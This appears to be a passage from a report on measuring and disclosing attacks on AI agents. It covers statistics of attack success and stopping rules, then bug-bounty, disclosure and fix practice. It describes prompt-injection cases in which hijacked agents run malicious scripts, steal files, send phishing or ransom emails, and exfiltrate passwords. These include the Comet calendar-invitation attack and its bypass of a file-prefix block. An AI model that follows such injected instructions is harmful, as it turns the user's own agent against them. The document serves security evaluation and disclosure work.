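If the attack works 0.5% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but mistakes 2% of failures for successes, the measured rate will be about 2.4%. More than four in five of the reported successes will actually be failures. Somebody should therefore read every reported success when a test needs a judge.

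### CAISI's agent-hijacking study

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes a test that held tasks back in this way. The target was an agent built on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. CAISI used the AgentDojo benchmark, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging service Slack and a bank. An attack succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's task.

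The strongest of the existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and testers from UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the workspace tasks, and measured them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about the agent's environment.

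The held-back tasks make the 81% easier to believe, because nobody could have fitted the attack to them. But CAISI doesn't say how many new attacks it compared, and picking the best of many on the same held-back tasks would raise the figure a little.

Attacks hijacked the model 11% of the time in a fixed test and 81% of the time in an adaptive one. A fixed test measures how well the developer has dealt with known attacks. The model had improved greatly by that measure since the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but an attacker who studied the new model could still hijack it most of the time. Nasr and colleagues found an even larger gap for Spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text to discourage the model from following instructions in it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks got past Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, while a search adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95%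 of the time.

CAISI also found that the benchmark left out some serious harms, so it added tasks in which the attacker tried to make the agent run a program from an untrusted address, steal the user's files in bulk, or send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently did what the attacker wanted.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now two years old, so the 81% can't be applied to the agents people use today, but the method is still current. In its later post on Gray Swan's competition, CAISI again argued that security tests have to keep changing because attackers tailor their techniques to each target.

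### Repeated attempts

Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the competition on the models they had originally broken, and many failed. A single success proves that the weakness exists, but estimating how often the attack works requires repeated trials.

An attacker can also keep trying. If every attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

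1 − (1 − p)^k

because the attacker fails overall only if every attempt fails. At 8.5%, the competition's rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an attacker needs about 8 attempts for an even chance of success. At 0.5%, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5, they need about 139, which is hardly an obstacle for somebody who sends emails automatically.

The formula can badly overstate the risk if it uses an average success rate. CAISI tried attacks with five different goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had had a 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The tasks must therefore have differed greatly, with some attacks working nearly every time and others hardly ever. For example, if attacks never worked on a fifth of tasks and worked 71% of the time on the rest, the average would be 57% for one attempt and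 80% after 25.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, and they show the same pattern. The last column shows what the formula predicts if every attempt has the average chance of success.

| Attempts | Reported success | Prediction from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
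| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

An average success rate can also hide which tasks are vulnerable. Suppose one agent has a 1% chance of being hijacked in each attempt, whatever the task, while another is always hijacked on one task in a hundred and never on the rest. Both score 1% when each task is attacked once. After 300 attempts per task, the attacker will have succeeded on about 95% of the first agent's tasks but still only 1% of the second's. The second agent's developer could remove the whole problem by fixing that one task.

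In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use how much requests vary in difficulty to predict how often a persistent attacker would succeed. In their model, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, where α is small when many requests are almost impossible to break. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method.

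A crude version of this can be applied to the Opus 4.5 figures. The share of cases that resisted fell from 66.4% after 10 attempts to 37% after 100. If another tenfold increase cut it by the same proportion, about 21% would resist after 1,000 attempts, and the attacker would succeed in the other 79%. This is only a guess from two points, but it is much more plausible than the near-certain success the simple formula predicts.

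The number of attempts can change which attack looks best. Feng and colleagues found that an attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than a rival on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. Testers should therefore publish the success rate for several numbers of attempts. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots the share of jailbreaks found at each stage of the budget and measures the area under the curve, so a method that succeeds early scores higher than one that reaches the same total late.

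They should also compare a new jailbreak with plain repetition. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 forbidden requests to Llama 2, an old open-weight model, 100 times each without changing a word. Their model judge flagged at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, while an author who read the answers informally put the share at 42%. A jailbreak that needs 100 attempts per request to succeed on half of them might therefore be no better than repetition.

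Anthropic now publishes results for repeated attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes an attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Attacks on Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time.

### Weighing severity

CAISI's average of 57% covered five very different harms. In the mildest, the agent sent an innocuous email to a stranger. In three others, it ran a malicious script, gave away a login code or sent phishing emails. In the worst, it emailed the user's five largest files to the attacker, deleted the originals and sent the user a ransom demand.

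Stealing the files succeeded less often than average, but it would do more damage than the innocuous email. A simple way to compare them is to multiply the chance of success by the loss. Suppose the email succeeds 90% of the time and costs the user $1, while the theft succeeds 5% of the time and costs $20,000. With these invented figures, the expected loss per attempt is $0.90 for the email and $1,000 for the theft. If the attempts are independent, the theft has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 tries.

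The malicious script was the most urgent case because it succeeded often and could let the attacker do almost anything on the user's computer. A team should rate a finding by what it leads to. CAISI later showed why with an attack chain against ChatGPT Agent that made two apparently unusable software flaws dangerous.

### What an empty search shows

Suppose a team makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be above zero. To see how high it could reasonably be, the team looks for the rate at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

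(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

The 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. If the true rate were higher than that, the team would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a success. This may not be very reassuring, because an attacker who sent 1,000 emails at a 1% success rate could expect about ten to work.

The bound also covers only the kind of attack that the team sampled. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, which gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on its success rate. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. A correct bound for coding could therefore be useless to somebody who deploys the model to click through web pages.

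The choice of attacker may matter as much as the environment. VentureBeat also reports that Gray Swan's adaptive attacker succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts at coding, before safeguards. This is a reason not to treat the earlier result of zero as conclusive for coding agents, though it doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is weaker, since the two tests may have differed in other ways.

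More recently, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will encounter, the 95% upper bound on the share it would fail is 2.3%. Trying each scenario 100 times would make the result for those scenarios more certain, but there would still be only 129 of them. Real attackers also look for the situation in which the agent is weakest, so the web pages they choose aren't a random sample.

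Attempts by human testers are rarely independent either. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts on its newest classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Dividing 3 by 198,000 gives an upper bound of about 0.0015% on the success rate per attempt, but many of those attempts were probably small revisions of earlier ones that had failed for the same reason.

Using hours avoids some of this problem. The same testers spent more than 1,700 hours, which gives an upper bound on the rate of about one universal jailbreak per 570 hours, assuming they would find them at a steady rate. But hours are hard to count. For its first classifier bounty, Anthropic estimated them by dividing the programme into short periods and counting those in which each participant was active. It chose the length of a period so that the total came close to what participants reported in a survey. Anthropic warns that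 participants may have overestimated their time, which would mean the search was smaller than it appears. A report of an empty search should therefore give the number of people and the approaches they tried, as well as the number of attempts and hours.

### Estimating what remains from two teams

If two teams search the same system separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

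Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 6 in common. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, its 15 findings imply a total of 50:

20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50

Together the teams found 29 different flaws (20 + 15 − 6), so about 21 remain unseen. This estimate is fragile because the numbers are so small. It would fall to about 15 if the teams had found seven flaws in common instead of six, and rise to 30 if they had found five.

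The method assumes the two searches are independent, meaning the second team is as likely to find a flaw the first team found as one the first team missed. Real teams often break this assumption because they read the same papers, use the same tools and start in the same places. They then find many of the same flaws, and the large overlap makes the estimated total too low.

Flaws that are easy to find have the same effect even if the teams have nothing in common. Suppose a system has 20 easy flaws and 80 hard ones, and each team has a 70% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 5% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team finds 18 flaws, 10 of which the other team also finds. The formula gives a total of about 32 instead of 100, because almost all the flaws that both teams find are easy ones.

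The estimate can also be too high. If one team tests only the software and the other only the model, they will have almost no findings in common, however thorough they are. The method works best when the teams have the same scope but different backgrounds, and even then it is safer to treat the result as a minimum.

The teams must also count the same thing. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI agents find vulnerabilities, agents triggered a vulnerability in 77 test configurations, but these covered only 19 distinct vulnerabilities. One team might report 77 findings and another 19. For attacks on models, it makes sense to count the underlying weaknesses rather than each prompt wording that exploits them.

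*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes another method, in which a company plants flaws to measure how well its testers find them. If they find 8 of 10 planted flaws and 24 real ones, the system probably has about 30 real flaws in total, provided the planted ones are equally hard to find. The paper also notes that an estimate of what remains may be of little use if developers change the code quickly and add new vulnerabilities.

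*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) argues that the number may be practically unlimited, so organisations should concentrate on fast patching and on systems that can withstand an attack. The results of Gray Swan's competition are consistent with this. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks on each model grew roughly in line with attempts, with no general sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked. But many of the successes reused the same method, so they don't show that the supply of new weaknesses is unlimited.

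#### Findings that turn up only once

A team can estimate how likely its next success is to reveal a new weakness, instead of estimating the total number of weaknesses. Suppose it has recorded 200 successful hijackings and sorted them by the weakness each one exploited, and 10 of those weaknesses appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next success will reveal a new weakness is 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. The reasoning is that if many weaknesses have appeared only once, there are probably others about as rare that haven't appeared yet.

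*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies this to reports from people who try software before its release. The result, which the paper calls a conservative upper bound, is conservative only on average. In one of the paper's simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the bound was at least as high as the true value only 53% of the time, so a team should leave a margin above it.

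The estimate also depends on who is searching. Reports from ordinary users show which defects users are likely to encounter, while a red team's findings reflect its habits. If the team has spent a month testing calendar invitations, the 5% is the chance that testing more of them will reveal something new.

### When to stop

The 95% bound assumes that the team chose the number of attempts in advance, but teams usually look at their results as they go. A team that recalculates the bound after every attempt and stops when it likes the answer will stop too early more than 5% of the time.

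*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) provides a bound that stays valid however often the team checks it. It works like a betting game in which a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the next session has at least a 1% chance of showing a new kind of failure. The gambler wins a little after each clean session, meaning one with no new kind of failure, and loses a lot after any other. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the team can reject the claim as soon as the gambler gets there. With the largest stake allowed, each clean session earns 1%, and reaching $20 takes about 300 clean sessions. The full method usually needs more sessions because it divides the starting money among different stakes and starting times.

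This bound assumes that the test sessions resemble the product's future use, or that the team knows how they differ and can correct for it. The assumption is reasonable for accidents, such as a coding agent deleting the wrong database, but an adversary deliberately sends inputs that ordinary users never would. A team can use the method to decide when to stop sampling one defined family of attacks, but it needs other rules for when to stop looking for new families.

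1. **Set the acceptable risk before testing, starting from the harm.** Suppose an attacker can send the email assistant 1,000 emails, and the developer wants less than a 5% chance that any of them steals the mailbox. Each email must then succeed less than about 0.005% of the time. To show this with 95% confidence, the team would need about 58,000 independent attempts without a success, and the result would still cover only one kind of attack. Where the harm is this serious, the developer should limit what the assistant can do instead of relying on an empty search.
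2. **Check that the search could have found something.** The team can plant a few flaws, or run its search on an older version with a weakness it already knows about. If the search misses these, its failure to find anything else means little.
3. **Bring in new people or methods before stopping.** Testers may run out of ideas long before the system runs out of flaws. If a new team with a fixed amount of time finds a serious weakness of a new kind, the search should continue.
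4. **Stop collecting examples once they no longer affect a decision.** If the developer has already agreed to remove the assistant's permission to send mail, another hundred successful injections that use it won't help. The time is better spent on a different path to the same harm.
5. **Give the result a date and conditions for reopening the search.** A new model, tool or permission should reopen it, and so should a published technique that the team hadn't tried. If an assistant that passed its tests in March gets a browser in June, the team has to test it again.

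## Reporting, fixing and publishing a finding

A team that finds a serious weakness has to give the developer enough information to fix it while keeping that information from attackers. This can take months even when both sides cooperate. In October 2025 Zenity found that a calendar invitation could make Perplexity's Comet browser steal files from its user's computer. In the attack that Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes, the invitation looked like one for an ordinary job interview, but it had instructions below a long stretch of blank lines. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, Comet followed the instructions to Zenity's website, which directed it to the user's folders. Comet opened a file of dummy passwords and sent them to Zenity's server by visiting a web address that contained them.

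| Date | Days since the report | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | 0 | Zenity reports the attack |
| 21 November | 30 | Bugcrowd, the platform handling the report, changes its severity to P1, the top level |
| 4 December | 43 | Perplexity acknowledges the flaw and says it is working on a fix |
| 23 January 2026 | 93 | Perplexity asks Zenity to test a fix |
| 27 January | 97 | Zenity finds a way around the fix and extends its publication deadline from 90 days to 120 |
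| 11 February | 112 | Perplexity issues a second patch |
| 13 February | 114 | Zenity confirms that it works |

Under the original deadline, Zenity could have published three days before the first fix arrived, and anyone could then have copied the attack. But while Zenity waited, Comet's users spent nearly four months exposed to an attack they hadn't heard of.

### Preparing the report

The finder should first repeat the attack from a fresh account, ideally with a colleague following the written steps. Until there is a fix, only people who need the working prompt should have it. Everyone else on the team can work from a description of the mechanism.

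Researchers should prove a flaw exists while doing as little damage as possible. Anthropic tells them to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, and not to keep any data they come across. In 2026, researchers at the startup Hacktron AI got into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and OpenAI's private code. According to Rai, in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, they proved their access by submitting a proposed change to the code and didn't explore sensitive information.

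*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a standard report form that covers the system, the time of the test, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. If the flaw is in a model's output, the finder also states how often the bad output appears. The table adapts the form to the email assistant, with invented results.

| Item | Example | Why the developer needs it |
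|---|---|---|
| Version and date | The model and app version, and the days of testing | Engineers may otherwise test a newer version and close the report |
| Settings | Memory on, and permission to send mail without confirmation | The attack may fail under other settings |
| Access used | An outside email address, with no view of the assistant's reasoning | This shows who could carry out the attack |
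| Steps | The email, the user's request and a full record of what the assistant did | Engineers may otherwise fix the wrong part |
| Success rate | 14 of 100 attempts, each in a new session | If the developer tries it only three times, it will fail every time about 64% of the time |
| Harm | A stranger receives a message from the inbox | The developer can compare it with other open reports |
| Other systems | One competitor's assistant followed the same email | Somebody has to tell the competitor |

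Developers receive many reports that are wrong. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* says that on 1 October 2026 Google paused reports of product flaws in its open-source programme until the end of the year, because automated submissions were increasing and most were invalid. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close theoretical reports written by AI. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI now pays a higher bounty for high-quality reports, because a reliable demonstration isolates the bug and shows when an attacker can use it.

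### Who receives reports

A software flaw usually has an obvious destination, but a jailbreak may have none. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Each company has several programmes, with different terms:

| Programme | Accepts | Payment | Main condition |
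|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Software flaws | Up to $172,000 with bonuses | Higher pay for high-quality reports |
| OpenAI safety | Agent hijacking and other abuse, but not most jailbreaks | Up to $7,500 | The problem must be consistently reproducible |
| OpenAI biological | Universal jailbreaks | Up to $50,000 | Apply and sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic security | Software flaws | Paid to the first person who reports the flaw | Agree the date of publication with Anthropic |
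| Anthropic biological | Universal jailbreaks | Up to $35,000 | Keep even fixed jailbreaks secret unless Anthropic consents |
| Anthropic hacking | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | None | No confidentiality agreement, but agree the date of publication |

The $7,500 limit comes from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program*, OpenAI may make exceptions to the programme's scope if a flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy.

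Anthropic is much more secretive about biological jailbreaks than hacking ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this to outside pressure after the US government's action over Fable 5. That may be right, but Anthropic could also think a leaked biological jailbreak would do more lasting harm.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google relies on the feedback buttons in its products because it thinks fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Researchers can't use those buttons to describe a method. SpaceXAI provides an email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

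Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated fixes for flaws that affect several vendors. The university reports that CERT/CC and its AI incident team can now review AI flaws, arrange disclosure with the affected companies and issue CVE numbers.

Government institutes can also pass findings on, as CAISI and UK AISI did when they reported flaws to OpenAI. But a researcher who has signed an agreement with one of the biological programmes may not be free to tell a government about a jailbreak, or to warn another developer. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement under which members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can share such information with each other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement. Without those figures, a researcher can't assume that a report to one member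 will reach the others. Anthropic asks researchers to report a vulnerability that affects several organisations to each of them separately.

#### Legal protection

Anthropic promises not to take legal action over security research that it judges to be in good faith. This safe harbor doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies whose software the researcher touches. Jailbreak researchers are in a weaker position because they break developers' usage policies by asking for forbidden content, and a security programme's safe harbor may not cover them if the programme excludes jailbreaks.

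Longpre and Appel want developers to refrain from legal action without evidence that a researcher broke published rules. Independent evaluators can also put some pressure on developers. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, warns in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that it may give no advance notice to developers who offer no reasonable safe harbor or have a record of retaliating against researchers.

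### Grading severity

The developer has to decide which reports to handle first. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for rating hacking-related jailbreaks. The grader adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily an attacker can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they could obtain it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond what they already have is rated 0 regardless of its other scores.

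Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a well-known flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious in December of that year if no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The grader can raise the level but not lower it. For example, the grader can raise it if the developer has no near-term fix or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with other open findings. Checking for such combinations might prevent the kind of mistake CAISI nearly made with ChatGPT Agent.

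A scale can't determine what a model should have refused. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who read the report that led to Fable 5's suspension, said the model refused to review insecure code for security issues but complied when asked to fix it. She described this as "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026), whereas the US government had treated it as grounds for export controls.

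Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria. They also argue that developers have a reason to understate a jailbreak's severity, because they want to advertise how well their models resist attack. They want developers to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. An appeal would have been useful in the Fable 5 dispute, where Anthropic was defending its own product and the government had no agreed scale to apply.

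### What different fixes guarantee

While engineers work on a fix, the developer can contain the problem by switching off a feature or requiring confirmation. For example, it might stop the email assistant from sending mail to new addresses for a week. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent within a day, so it had little need for such a measure. Perplexity took three months to produce its first fix, and Zenity's timeline lists no temporary restriction before then.

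| Fix | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software patch | The corrected code no longer makes that mistake | Another route may reach the same fault, and customers may not install the patch |
| Narrower permission | The agent can't take the blocked action, whatever it reads | An attacker can still hijack it and use its other permissions |
| New classifier | No attack is certain to fail, but the developer can measure how many it blocks | Attackers can disguise their requests, and the classifier may block harmless ones |
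| Retraining | No attack is certain to fail, but the model becomes less likely to comply | Attacks unlike the training examples may still work |

Perplexity changed Comet's code so that the agent can't open addresses on the user's own disk, regardless of the prompt. The user can still open them. Perplexity also made the agent ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions, but this is a weaker safeguard because it depends on the model recognising that an action is sensitive.

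Comet's first block on local files rejected addresses that began with the usual prefix for such files. Zenity got around it by adding another prefix in front, which browsers use to display a page's source code. Checking where an address leads would have been safer than checking how it begins. Even the corrected block protects only local files, so a hijacked Comet might still misuse accounts where the user is logged in.

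Ordinary patches can also be incomplete, especially if an AI model writes them. TechRadar describes a test by researchers at the security company 1Password in which 49.3% of AI-written patches left at least one existing way to exploit the flaw. Another 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed how the application behaved. The models did much better when given more background information.

#### Why retraining leaves variants

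Retraining makes safe responses more likely, but it doesn't check every future action against a rule. A model retrained on fake calendar notices might learn to distrust all instructions in outside text, or only those in text that looks like a calendar notice. The developer can't tell which by looking at the training examples.

This may be why Gemini 2.5 resisted most of Google's old attacks but often failed against new ones aimed at its calendar tool. OpenAI tries to address this by searching for attacks again after each round of retraining for Atlas. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples, so a fix need not be narrow. But the developer has to try variants of the attack to find out how far a fix extends.

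The search for variants should cover changes to the attack's language, entry point, tool and final step. ZombieAgent got past OpenAI's earlier fix by changing only the final step. Working on several related flaws together also helps. Anthropic is preparing a broader repair for attacks that bypass Claude Code's permission prompt, and will probably close new reports as duplicates if the repair covers them. Closing them avoids repeat payments for one weakness, but gives researchers less reason to send the unusual variants that would best test the repair.

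The finder should withhold some variants of the attack for the retest. If the developer receives all 40 working prompts and retrains the model on them, a clean result may show only that the model has learned those 40. Sending 30 and testing with the other 10 gives better evidence. Transluce reserves the right to withhold some attack strings for this reason.

### How a patch can guide attackers

When customers install software themselves, attackers can work out the flaw from the fix and exploit it before everyone has updated. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could do this with their safeguards switched off.

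For Firefox, the researchers used 18 fixes to its JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. They gave each model the source code change, the component's name, the severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. They left out the security advisory and the original bug report. A model first had to crash only the unpatched version, then write an exploit that read a secret from a file outside the engine's sandbox.

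They also tested 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft doesn't publish the kernel's source code, so the models worked from the compiled programs and Microsoft's short advisory. An exploit had to give an account with few rights full control of the machine. The table gives the results for Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the tests, which had three attempts at each task.

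| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws the model could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Reported time or cost | First exploit in just under an hour, all eight in about 12 hours | $15,700 for the exploits, or about $2,000 each |

Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, produced two Firefox exploits and none for Windows. In the Firefox test, Mozilla released the corrected browser a median of 19 days after publishing a fix in its code. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. Xiao and colleagues also note that Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

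These tests covered only part of an attack. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser, and the Windows attacker already had an account on the machine. A criminal would also have to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Anthropic tested its own models and chose types of flaw that it could grade automatically. Even so, the study is good evidence that defenders can no longer count on an exploit taking several weeks to write.

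Severity ratings based on human skill may therefore be too low. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of them.

Delaying the advisory may also help less than developers expect, since the models attacked Firefox without an advisory. Developers gain more by shortening the time between a public change and an installed update. Mozilla has moved its small updates from roughly monthly to weekly.

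The timing of publication should depend on who installs the fix. When Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, customers had nothing to install, and there was no patch for attackers to compare with the old code. People who run their own Langflow servers have to update them, so the maintainers should release the warning and the patch together. Otherwise attackers may notice the flaw before those users do.

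### Secrecy when there is no complete fix

Many flaws in models can't be fully patched, so waiting for a complete fix could mean waiting forever. Suppose a universal jailbreak produces help with biological weapons, and retraining only makes it less reliable. Publishing the prompt would help attackers, but most users couldn't do anything with it. The problem is worse for open-weight models because their developers can't recall downloaded copies. Cases like these are the best argument for the longer disclosure periods that Sinha and colleagues recommend.

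Transluce's policy sometimes leads to the opposite answer. For a security vulnerability with a specific, feasible fix, Transluce normally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days. For flaws in a model's behaviour, it considers whether the developer is likely to fix them during the waiting period. If not, delaying publication may only keep customers from choosing a safer product. The two positions are consistent if the decision depends on who can use the information. Customers can act on a warning that a chatbot gives dangerous mental health advice, but a working weapons jailbreak is useful mainly to attackers, and Transluce says it may withhold such details.

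Publication also puts pressure on developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that a company may prefer not to acknowledge a report, because proof that it knew of the danger could help someone sue it for negligence. Google's *Expanding Transparency* describes a more open approach to software flaws. Google will automatically publish reports that are submitted from 1 December 2026 and earn a reward of at least $10,000, waiting at least 30 days after the fix. Researchers can stay anonymous and propose edits.

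A compromise is to publish the harm, the affected versions, the success rate and the status of the fix, but withhold the working prompt. Supporters of secrecy can reply that a capable attacker may need only a hint, and the n-day study supports this claim. But an attacker with the same tools may also find the flaw without one.

#### When somebody else finds it

Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Part of the increase probably comes from having more reports overall. Honest researchers sent these reports, so the figure doesn't show how often criminals find the same flaws, but it suggests that people with similar AI tools often do. OpenAI's GPT-Red and another research group also found the same kind of attack at about the same time.

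Secrecy loses value with time. Suppose 20 groups are searching the email assistant independently, and each has a 1% chance per month of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one finds it within *m* months is

1 − 0.99^(20m)

With these invented figures, the chance is 18% after one month, 45% after three and 91% after a year. A short delay while the developer prepares a fix makes sense, but keeping the attack secret permanently would soon do little to protect users. Even the first months are risky if one of those groups is criminal, so the developer has to watch for the attack while the report is still secret.

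The developer can turn the report into a description of suspicious behaviour and search for it in stored activity that predates the report. For the Comet attack, the developer could look for an agent that reads a calendar invitation, opens local files and then contacts an unfamiliar site. Searching only for Zenity's wording would miss a translated version of the attack. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 include offline monitoring, which examines activity afterwards.

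Attackers may be easiest to catch while they are still testing an attack. Zenity refined its invitation through many trial runs between two accounts, and notes that this activity gives defenders a chance to detect the attack. Once the invitation worked reliably, an attacker would need only one attempt against the real target. If monitoring shows that somebody is already using the attack, the developer should warn users and restrict the feature, even before a fix is ready.

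### Two proposals for a better system

Longpre and Appel summarise a 2025 paper with 34 authors that covers security flaws and other harms, such as bad mental health advice. The paper proposes a standard report form, safe harbor and flaw bounties with a broad scope. It also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone affected, including developers, app makers and sites that host models. For sensitive flaws, the center would set a waiting period before publication and consider requests to extend it.

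In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) introduce FLARE-AI, a tool for sending one flaw report to many organisations. They estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more. The tool's form has six required fields and up to 30 altogether. When they released it in July 2026, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly.

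The two-tier proposal by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, which the newsletter AI Frontiers published in August 2026, concentrates on jailbreaks. Developers could carry out the first tier immediately:

- **Limit confidentiality agreements.** Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period, and could tell governments and other affected developers.
- **Publish the severity criteria.** Experts could then check a grade and appeal against it.
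- **Accept reports all year.** Programmes would cover biological, hacking and other serious harms.
- **Share jailbreak data and defences.** Developers would do this routinely and disclose how much they use the existing agreement.

In the second tier, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would allow a limited period for fixes, then help the finder publish. The developers would pay for the bounties, and the clearinghouse would publish how long it took to fix each model.

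The clearinghouse would solve the problem of a jailbreak that works on five companies' models when its finder may tell only one of them. But criminals and foreign governments would want to steal its collection of working jailbreaks. The clearinghouse could reduce this risk by keeping only descriptions and sending the prompts directly to the affected developers. It would also need biosecurity experts to grade biological jailbreaks, since people who coordinate the disclosure of software flaws don't usually know biosecurity.

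Sinha and colleagues' objection to separate AI disclosure centres applies less to FLARE-AI, because it connects to CERT/CC's existing process instead of replacing it. Developers can also improve their own terms without waiting for a clearinghouse. Anthropic already lets researchers report hacking jailbreaks to other companies and publish them after agreeing on a date. It could offer biological researchers similar terms while forbidding them to publish the prompts and answers.
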